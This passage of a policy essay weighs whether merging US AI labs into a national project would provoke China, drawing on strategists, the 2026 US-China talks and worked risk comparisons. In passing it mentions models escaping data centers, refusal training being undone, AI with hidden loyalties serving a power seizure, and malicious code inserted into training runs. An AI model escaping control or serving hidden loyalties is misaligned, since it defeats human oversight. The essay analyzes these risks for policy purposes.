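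If each company has a 90 percent chance of honoring a pause and the companies decide independently, the chance that all comply is 73 percent with three companies and 59 percent with five. A single project with the same reliability would have a 90 percent chance of complying. China would also have only one organization to inspect.

The events of June 2026 weaken the argument, because they show that a government can heavily restrict AI companies without owning them. A single government letter ended every customer's access to two of the world's most capable models. The letter restricted only access, so Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept developing the models, whereas a pause that satisfied China would have to cover training as well. But Congress could give the government the power to stop training without merging any companies.

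Forethought argues that if the government justified the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. A company whose managers were frightened by their own model would not have promised voters that it would beat China, though it would still have to worry about competitors.

Central control also doesn't solve the commitment problem. Patell and Guest add that a penalty big enough to keep the United States to its word today might look trivial once AI had made the country far more powerful. A single project would make the United States better able to keep a promise, but it would also give a future president a more powerful tool for breaking one. Chinese leaders who mainly fear an accident might welcome a project that Washington could switch off, but those who mainly fear Washington would have less reason to.

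### Secret, allied and Chinese projects

A secret project is no more provocative than the companies around it until someone discovers it. But it could hardly replace those companies in secret, because their customers would notice if it took most of their chips and researchers. To keep the project secret, the government would have to leave the companies running and add a hidden competitor, giving up many of the benefits of consolidation.

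Secrecy also creates suspicion where no project exists. Conner notes that the administration hasn't published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Chinese analysts can see that the NSA is running classified tests on private models under unpublished rules, which could look to them like the early stages of a secret project.

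An allied project would add the chips, money and researchers of other rich countries, and could have a longer lead than the United States would have alone. Forethought's note is about a single Western project of this kind rather than a purely American one. China might see an allied project as an alliance formed to contain it. But a dozen governments would find it harder than one to agree to use superintelligence for conquest, and some of them would want to keep trading with China. An allied project would also put data centers in smaller states, where a rival might be less afraid to attack them than in the United States, though American companies already build in such states, including the Abu Dhabi campus that was threatened.

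If China merged its laboratories first, an American merger could no longer provoke it into doing so. American leaders could present their own project as a response, and Chinese leaders would find it harder to call the American project an unprovoked bid for monopoly. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), AGI is already a top priority in the Chinese Communist Party's increasingly centralized system for planning technology. That falls short of a merger, but American supporters of a national project can cite it. A Chinese project that was ahead would be more dangerous, since RAND's researchers thought a state would be more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

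When Stokes advised Washington to study how it might stop China from developing AGI, China had declared no national project, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were doing much of the work. The companies' private status did not stop an American strategist from considering intervention, and there is little reason to expect Chinese strategists to give more weight to OpenAI's private status.

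## How a project could be made less threatening

A government can make its AGI project less threatening, but it can't remove the threat entirely. It can keep the project out of the campaign against Chinese laboratories that Harris and Harris want theirs to join, stop describing the work as a race for dominance, and let foreign inspectors into the data centers. But if the project succeeds, the United States will still have a superintelligence, and China will have to live with whatever a future president does with it.

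Most proposals for reassuring China do much more to address its fear of American dominance than its fear that American engineers would lose control of the system.

### Signals that cost something

The fullest proposal of this kind is the February 2026 paper by Patell and Guest. They want the United States to show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if American AI made that easy. They argue that this is in the United States' own interest, since a war with China would severely harm the United States even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a nuclear war.

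A promise alone would not be enough. AI might make the United States so powerful that it would face almost no consequences for breaking its word, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A new president may also have different aims, or the same president may want more after gaining the power to get it, which they call the type shift problem.

They therefore look for signals that cost something to send. The cost can fall at different times:

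| Kind of signal | When the United States pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A law that makes the president consult Congress before a first strike |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems refuse to help subjugate another country |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research, and for audits of the systems, year after year |
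| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips held in a third country, which can seize them if the United States attacks |

A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a war, and dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to send a signal that prevented a Chinese attack. An aggressive government would give up as much as 110, because it would avoid the war and later gain the 100. The aggressive government would therefore match any sunk cost the restrained one would accept, and China would learn nothing from the signal. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

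Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than 100. An aggressive government would still make the promise, because it also wants to avoid a Chinese attack, but it would then have a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest doubt that public disapproval could be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other governments might be unable to punish a country that had become so strong.

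A law restricting first strikes (surprise attacks meant to prevent retaliation) would make them somewhat harder to launch, though presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress first. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill that never passed covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and end within hours. Covert action is another loophole, since the president can sometimes notify only eight leaders of Congress.

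Chips held abroad would give China a more reliable assurance than a president's reputation. The United States could keep using them remotely, so it would not need a date for their return. Setting a date would weaken the assurance, because an aggressive government could wait for it. The host country would have to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, before American forces could retrieve them.

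It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, because AI could make the United States far richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts.

### Removing the option

A stronger kind of commitment, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make it impossible for the United States to subjugate a rival. AI developers already publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave. A specification could require the AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that it would refuse to help plan an attack on China even if the president asked.

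Nobody can yet build an AI that reliably refuses prohibited requests. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo much of the training that produces refusals. China would need proof that the United States had not done this, and that it had no other powerful AI in a secret data center. Even a model that obeyed the restriction could contribute to ordinary science that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. Making the restriction permanent might solve that last problem, but it could also make a dangerous mistake in the system harder to correct.

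Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal to reassure anyone. Their sensors would also have to resist deception from both sides, since the United States might fake an attack to unlock the weapons and China might hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that disables itself when it enters Chinese airspace is a simpler version, because it only has to detect its own location.

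These measures could prevent an attack even if they only partly reassured China. Suppose Chinese leaders think each of the three conditions for being "trampled" is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, which gives a 51 percent chance of losing their independence. If American restraint halved the probability they assign to the United States wanting to trample them, the overall chance would fall to 26 percent. A government prepared to attack at 30 percent would wait. The reassurance would also only have to last until China caught up or found another way to protect itself.

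### What changes if the government runs the project

Patell and Guest aim most of their measures at the government, because the armed forces would carry out an attack whoever had built the AI. They don't compare a national project with private companies. A project would probably make some of the measures easier and others harder:

- Congress could write the duty to consult it into the law that funds the project. With private companies, it would have to pass a separate law on the use of force, and such bills have repeatedly failed.
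- A project could spend more than companies do on research into reliable refusals. But Congress usually provides money one year at a time, so China could not count on later installments unless the law guaranteed them.
- A government that owned the chips could move some abroad without having to persuade any shareholders. It would also be giving a foreign host physical access to hardware that ran its most secret models.
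- One project could apply one specification to everything it built. But Chinese researchers can test a commercial model by asking it for forbidden help, and they could not test a model that never left a closed compound.

A national project gives the government more power to make commitments, but outsiders have fewer ways to check them. Outsiders would regain some visibility if the project sold or published some of its models, although the government could still keep different versions for itself.

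### MAIM's stabilizing measures

Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the threat of sabotage but try to stop it from leading to war. Each power would tell its rivals how it would respond to a destabilizing project, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. States would improve their cyberattacks so that they would not need missiles, and keep AI chips away from extremists and reckless governments. They would also build their data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos.

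Remote sites would save lives if a rival attacked, but they might also make an attack more tempting. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a government can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then be more likely to escalate. Few governments would adopt that policy openly. Still, a rival might expect a milder response if it destroyed a desert compound without killing many people than if it bombed a suburb.

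Inspection is the measure most likely to reassure a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand it. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting. An AI could read the code and commands at a site and report whether the site was creating a destabilizing model, without revealing other secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, so neither would accept one that the other had built alone.

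In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see both commercial and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks. A national project could help if it kept military work on separate chips in separate buildings, but if it also ran the country's chatbots, it would make military and civilian AI harder to tell apart.

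### RAND's objections to MAIM

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that MAIM would make war more likely. They warned that each side would watch the other's AI work for a moment of danger it might not recognize, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates earlier objections to threatening a preventive attack on a rival's AI project. He argues that the threat is not believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could provide good enough evidence to justify starting a war. And the threat might encourage a country to race faster, because once it had superintelligence it could block the attack.

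Mazarr adds that MAIM keeps the peace by having each side ready to strike first. He sees this as a reversal of nuclear deterrence, in which neither side could gain by doing so.

The objection that an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of targets is strong for a dispersed private industry but much weaker for a single compound that holds most of a country's chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to rely on hackers and insiders, who don't need to destroy hundreds of buildings. So a concentrated national project would make MAIM's threat more believable, while competing companies at many sites are closer to the situation Mazarr describes.

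### Resilience and mutual restraint

Two strategies from RAND are meant to make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is neither to win the race nor to slow it. China would gain less by attacking an industry that could recover quickly, and the United States would have less reason to panic if China pulled ahead.

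An anonymous blog post, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), describes the plan as dispersing and hardening infrastructure and creating new agencies, including an intelligence center to monitor foreign AI. The author doubts that this would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest. A more serious objection is that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a country that had survived the transition might only have delayed its defeat.

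Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would show restraint in using any new power that AI gave it. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which for Mazarr includes guarding data centers, protecting power grids, and preparing the public for disasters. He accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries.

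Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. He expects it to come through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he thinks many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. China would then never face a single last chance to act. He concedes that a clear threshold could change this. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems that did their own research could fit a decade of progress into a year, and at that speed neither government could rely on having time to adapt.

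Mazarr wants the United States to keep pace, so his strategy could include a national project intended to stop China from getting far ahead, but not one intended to dominate China. Both kinds of project would need the same chips and researchers, and China would have to judge which kind the United States was pursuing.

### When protection looks like preparation

These strategists give contradictory advice about whether a national project should protect its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want the data centers to stay vulnerable, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept cities vulnerable to nuclear attack. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden them. Mueller writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

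Hardening can alarm a rival by suggesting that the builder plans to dominate it. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 percent chance that the United States is preparing to dominate them. They think a government with that aim would bury its data centers 90 percent of the time, and a government that only feared attack would do so 30 percent of the time. If they discover that the United States is burying its data centers, their estimate rises to 43 percent. Discovering backup copies of the model weights would hardly change their estimate, since any careful developer would keep them. The blog post on the Rideout strategy similarly warns that Beijing could interpret hardening as "breakout preparation".

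Mueller thinks many protective measures avoid this problem. Spare capacity gives a country little power to attack anyone, and being able to trace a cyberattack to its source seems useful in every case. This reasoning is less convincing for a project aimed at superintelligence, because China fears that the project will succeed, and anything that protects the project makes success more likely.

Mazarr's strategy contains a similar conflict, since he wants the United States to hide parts of its AI infrastructure and also to be transparent about its intentions. The government could announce how many chips the project had without revealing where they were. But China could not verify the number without finding the chips, and it could then attack them.

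To protect a project with the least political trouble, a government could start with backups, background checks on staff and better cyber defenses. It could hold off on missile defenses and deep bunkers, and offer to give them up in return for inspections or a Chinese promise not to attack. Many American officials would probably refuse that bargain because it would leave the project open to a missile strike.

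### A joint international project

If Chinese scientists worked inside the project, Beijing would not have to rely on American promises. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a "CERN for AI" to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A joint AI project would face the same difficulty if American companies were still ahead when it began.

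How far the partnership reassured China would depend on its details. If all the data centers were in the United States, a president could expel the Chinese staff and keep the machines. If each country hosted half the chips and held a copy of the weights, neither could take everything, though either could still leave and continue alone. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let each partner stop the work. A switch would also help in an accident if someone noticed the danger in time and the AI had not already escaped the data center.

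A joint project would also remove the pressure to finish before the other side, which is one reason a builder might neglect safety. But the project could still lose control of its system, and there might then be no independent project able to contain the damage.

Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the project. For this, the allies would need real power over it, such as a veto on military uses. If they only supplied money and chips, China would see a stronger opponent with no new limits.

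If the United States and China did join forces, the states left outside would have more to fear. Russia, which Delaney thinks may already have more reason than China to attack, could no longer hope that the two leading powers would restrain each other. It would also have to attack both to stop the project, which would make an open strike much more dangerous, so Russia might prefer covert sabotage or use its nuclear arsenal to bargain for a share. Weaker countries without nuclear weapons would have little to bargain with, so a joint project could leave them subject to a monopoly that nobody could challenge.

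### What the US-China talks had produced by December 2026

The United States and China were nowhere near a joint project in December 2026. But their officials had held a first dialogue on AI shortly before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

After the visit, both governments published commitments, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. President Trump had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American text's use of "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI" is less significant than it looks.

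The leaders' remarks were more varied. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump meant to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's official account, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. That account reflects what China wanted known about the conversation and does not bind the United States.

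Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and Chinese officials could take that as better evidence of American intentions than anything Trump said there.

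The incident channel could be valuable to a national project. If a model escaped from an American laboratory, or a fire in a data center looked like sabotage, the two governments could use the channel to exchange information before either retaliated. But the September commitments on AI do not provide for inspections or limit what either country may build. They also do not include the pledge Mazarr would start with, that neither country will attack the other's AI development.

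## Provocation weighed against the safety gains of consolidation

A national project that made war more likely could still be the safer choice if it made losing control of AGI much less likely. Supporters of consolidation claim four gains: less racing between American developers, stronger security, a longer lead that would give the project time to be careful, and one accountable body able to halt development. China's response could shrink or reverse each of these gains.

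### What a merger offers and what a rival could take back

Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to skimp on safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute. A merger would remove domestic competitors, but Forethought points out that teams inside one project may still race each other, and that competition also benefits safety. A merger would weaken companies' incentives to scrutinize one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers with safer products.

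Merging the American companies would end a race between them that Congress could have slowed by law. But if the merger led China to speed up, the United States would be in a fiercer race, which it could slow only by agreement with China.

Stronger security would help most against weaker thieves. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high if private companies continue with little regulation and low under a US national project, partly because dangerous models would spread less. China is a much more capable thief than a terrorist group, and a merger would give it a stronger motive to steal. Forethought therefore thinks a merger might do more to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep China from stealing them. Each theft by China would also cut into the American lead.

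That lead is the most attractive of the four gains. A country that is far ahead can slow down and stay ahead, so moving faster now might allow more caution later. On the crude estimate given earlier, pooling chips could stretch a six-month American lead to 17 months. If the project wanted to spend 12 months on safety work between reaching human-level AI and building superintelligence, it could finish that work and still be five months ahead. But if China pooled its own chips and closed the gap by eight months, the lead would be only nine months, and the project would have to drop three months of safety work or let China overtake it. China may not have enough chips to respond so strongly, which Forethought lists as one way its own pessimism could be wrong.

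Much safety research is of little use without the ability to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers know how to handle AI safely up to a certain level of capability. Safety research raises that level, and tests show when a new system is about to exceed it, which helps only if developers can then hold the system back.

A single project could hold back a system without losing customers to an American competitor, but its leaders would still worry about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competitive pressure weakens such restraint and encourages secrecy, which makes public accountability harder. A project that feared sabotage would have good reason to classify its test results. Few people outside the government could then tell whether the project's leaders had ignored a warning.

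Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high with or without a national project. Their categories are too broad to rule out that a project would lower this risk by a few percentage points, and a reduction of that size could determine whether the project is worth the risk of provoking sabotage or attack. But they expect a national project to rush, which would undermine the main safety argument for having one.

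### Forethought's verdict

Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing Western AGI development would be good or bad. Its tentative best guess is that centralizing would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have no Western competitor with similar technology, so it would have less reason to sell its best models widely or cheaply, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. It would also be closer to the president than several companies could be. Forethought worries that such a project could more easily train AI systems with secret loyalties to one person or group, because fewer outside experts could discover them. The people in charge might then use those systems to seize permanent control.

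This objection would apply even if every foreign government welcomed the project. A project with excellent safeguards against a coup could also still frighten China.

Barnett and Scher doubt that having several companies would necessarily spread power widely. They expect AI to produce great economic inequality in any case, and note that someone trying to seize power could use extortion or other tools even with many developers. They call the net effect unclear, although they rate the risk of a bad permanent political order as high under a national project and medium under light regulation.

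Forethought also thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of a project matters more than the difference between one project and several. For example, a government could limit its project to the initial training of models and safety testing, and require it to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Such a project would be less powerful, and the government could show China that it had a commercial purpose. But a future government could remove these limits more easily than it could rebuild an industry of independent competitors.

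### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how provocation and safety trade off. Suppose a major conflict is 0.3 times as bad as a loss-of-control catastrophe. Each option's score is its percentage risk of losing control plus 0.3 times its percentage risk of major conflict, so a lower score is better.

| Option | Loss of control | Major conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | 10% | 2% | 10 + 0.6 = 10.6 |
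| One project, weak foreign response | 7% | 4% | 7 + 1.2 = 8.2 |
| One project, strong foreign response | 9.5% | 6% | 9.5 + 1.8 = 11.3 |

The project is still the better choice if China responds weakly, even though the project then doubles the risk of conflict, but a strong response removes most of the project's safety gain and makes it the worse choice.

The project could lose that gain even if it stayed just as careful, because the total risk includes accidents in China. Suppose the companies' 10 percent risk consists of 7 percentage points from American AI and 3 from Chinese AI. The project cuts the American part to 4, which brings the total to 7 percent. If China then rushes and its part rises to 5.5, the total rises to 9.5 percent.

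The break-even rule follows from the scores. The project is worthwhile as long as the extra conflict risk, multiplied by the weight on conflict, is smaller than the reduction in the risk of losing control. So:

**tolerable rise in conflict risk = safety gain ÷ weight on conflict**

If the foreign response is weak, the safety gain is three percentage points. Dividing by 0.3 gives a tolerable rise in conflict risk of 10 points, far above the actual rise of two. If the response is strong, the gain is half a point and the tolerable rise is about 1.7 points, below the actual rise of four. The starting level of conflict risk doesn't matter, because both options share it.

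The table below gives the tolerable rise, in percentage points, for other values.

| Safety gain | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 point | 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 3 points | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The right weight depends on the kind of conflict a person has in mind and how bad a loss of control would be. Someone who thinks that losing control means human extinction, but that humanity would recover from a war, might choose a weight well below 0.3. Someone who expects nuclear war to destroy civilization might choose a weight close to 1. In the example, the project is better at any weight below 1.5 if the foreign response is weak, but only at weights below 0.125 if the response is strong.

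If a national project reduces the risk of losing control of AI by a fixed proportion, the gain depends on how high that risk was to begin with. Going from 10 percent to 7 is a 30 percent reduction. If the companies' risk were only 2 percent, the same proportional reduction would gain 0.6 points and justify a two-point rise in conflict risk. If it were 50 percent, the reduction would gain 15 points and justify a 50-point rise. So people who are very worried about losing control should accept more provocation, provided they believe a merger would help. Forethought's paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others' estimates, and acknowledges that a higher estimate could change its verdict.

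A government would have to decide before it knew how China would respond. If it put the chance of a strong response at *q*, the project's expected score would be 8.2 + 3.1*q*. This is below the companies' score of 10.6 if *q* is less than about 77 percent. On these numbers, a government could think a strong response more likely than not and still be right to merge the companies.

The risk of concentrated power could reverse that conclusion by itself. Suppose a seizure of power is half as bad as a loss of control, and a merger raises its likelihood from 1 percent to 8 percent. The companies' score would then rise by 0.5 to 11.1. Even if China did not respond and the risk of conflict stayed at 2 percent, the project would score 7 + 0.6 + 4 = 11.6.

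### Whether sabotage could make AI safer

The comparison treats conflict as pure harm, but a cyberattack that delayed superintelligence might give researchers time to make it safe. In that case, a project that provoked sabotage might be safer because of it. Delaney considers what sabotage would be worth by comparing three scenarios:

- **Sabotage escalates.** The United States and China fight a nuclear war. The value of this scenario depends on how much damage the war does, especially to humanity's long-term future.
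- **Sabotage succeeds.** The two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown. Its value is the chance of solving alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the two countries share.
- **China does not attack.** The United States races to superintelligence alone. Its value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

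Delaney assigns no numbers to these scenarios, but we can invent some to see when sabotage might be worth the risk. Suppose a safe future dominated by the United States is worth 1 and a safe shared future is worth 0.9. Losing control and nuclear war are each worth 0, so war counts as much worse here than it did with the 0.3 weight. Sabotage leads either to a negotiated slowdown or to nuclear war.

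| Chance of solving alignment without delay | Chance with delay | Value of a US race | Value of a slowdown | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.86 | None |
| 60% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 10% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 72% |

If alignment is fairly easy, the extra time doesn't justify even having to share the future with China. If alignment is very hard without a delay, even a large risk of war might be acceptable. So people who agree about how China would behave can still disagree about whether to want sabotage. Someone who would rather see power shared than held by one country would also place a higher value on a slowdown than the one in the table.

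However, these figures rest on the assumption that successful sabotage leads to a slowdown. The United States might instead continue in underground data centers or spread its training across many sites, as Delaney notes. It would then lose some months and become more hostile without agreeing to be more careful.

A delay caused by sabotage may also improve safety less than a delay reached by agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce competition leads developers to use people and AI systems for increasing capabilities and "fending off adversaries" instead of for safety. If a project would take 12 months to reach superintelligence and devote 30 percent of its labor to safety, its safety work would equal 3.6 months of the whole project's labor. If sabotage stretches the schedule to 18 months but the project cuts its safety share to 15 percent, that falls to 2.7 months. China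 might also move people from safety research to guarding its laboratories against retaliation.

The sabotage itself could make a model less safe. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting its own models. The military could become reluctant to use them, and safety researchers could have to look for hidden malicious code as well as ordinary flaws, and they might not find it.

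A delay still has some value if the project uses it well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that when AI progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next one arrives. Slowing down gives researchers longer with systems they can still control. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge the argument that safety researchers need more capable models to study, in which case a delay would slow safety research too.

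Anyone who relies on sabotage to gain time has to give up part of the security argument for merging AGI projects, because measures that stop thieves also tend to stop saboteurs. Delaney says people who favor a standoff based on sabotage might want data centers to have less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the centers are doing and attack them without missiles.

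### Getting the gains without a merger

The case for a merger is weaker if the government could get similar safety gains by regulating the companies. Detailed proposals for such regulation existed by the end of 2026.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes several details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access employees have. The government could block a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable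 risk.

Amodei also wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop future ones. He hopes this will prevent AI from designing its own successors without human understanding. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own new models.

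Congress is considering three bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest:

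- Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harmed other people.
- A federal testing center could limit how quickly a model's capabilities grew and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research.

These powers would give supporters much of what they want from one accountable body. A regulator that could stop every company's most dangerous work would reduce racing, because no company could gain by ignoring the rules. It could do this without owning the models, so it would concentrate less power than a single government project. It would also look less like a military program, although Chinese officials might still worry about how the government used what its evaluators learned.

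Security is harder to achieve through testing and waiting periods. Forethought suggests that the government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to meet a high standard. The companies would still have more systems to protect than a single project would, but a thief who stole one company's model weights would not get everything the country had.

Waiting periods of the length Amodei wants would delay AI progress by only a few months. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delays are short because researchers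 can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. Getting that much time would require a longer delay, which would use up more of the American lead. If the United States were six months ahead and Chinese companies did not slow down, a four-month delay would leave a lead of only two months.

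Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. A merger would not provide enough time either, since even a 17-month lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks are needed. If the merger alarmed China, it might also make a deal harder to reach.

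Amodei is more confident that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he argues that it has other ways to slow China down, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees. One of those ways is to restrict exports of advanced chips, and Amodei wants the restrictions to continue while the two countries coordinate on safety. China may see them as hostile, so regulating companies at home while holding China back could also be provocative.

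The proposals may also come too late or end up too weak. None of the three bills is law. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office presents the plan behind the SAFE AI Act as bipartisan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but Hashim and colleagues count only one Republican backer. They also note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not start until mid-2028.

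AI companies will try to shape whatever legislation passes. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers before Amodei published his principles. He argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI means or how to enforce it, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version unless someone works this out first.

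Weak regulation would strengthen the case for a merger, as Forethought acknowledges. But a government that could not write good rules for companies might also struggle to run a safe project. Forethought expects good regulation and a well-run project to go together, since both depend heavily on the government's competence.

Regulation makes the companies a stronger alternative to the project in the worked comparison. Suppose good rules cut the companies' risk of losing control from 10 percent to 8, while greater government involvement raises the risk of conflict from 2 percent to 2.5. Their score falls from 10.6 to 8.75. The project still does better if China responds weakly, but a government should now choose it only if it sees less than about an 18 percent chance of a strong response, compared with 77 percent before. If the rules came too late to reduce the risk of losing control, the threshold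 would rise to about 82 percent, because the companies would be slightly more provocative but no safer.
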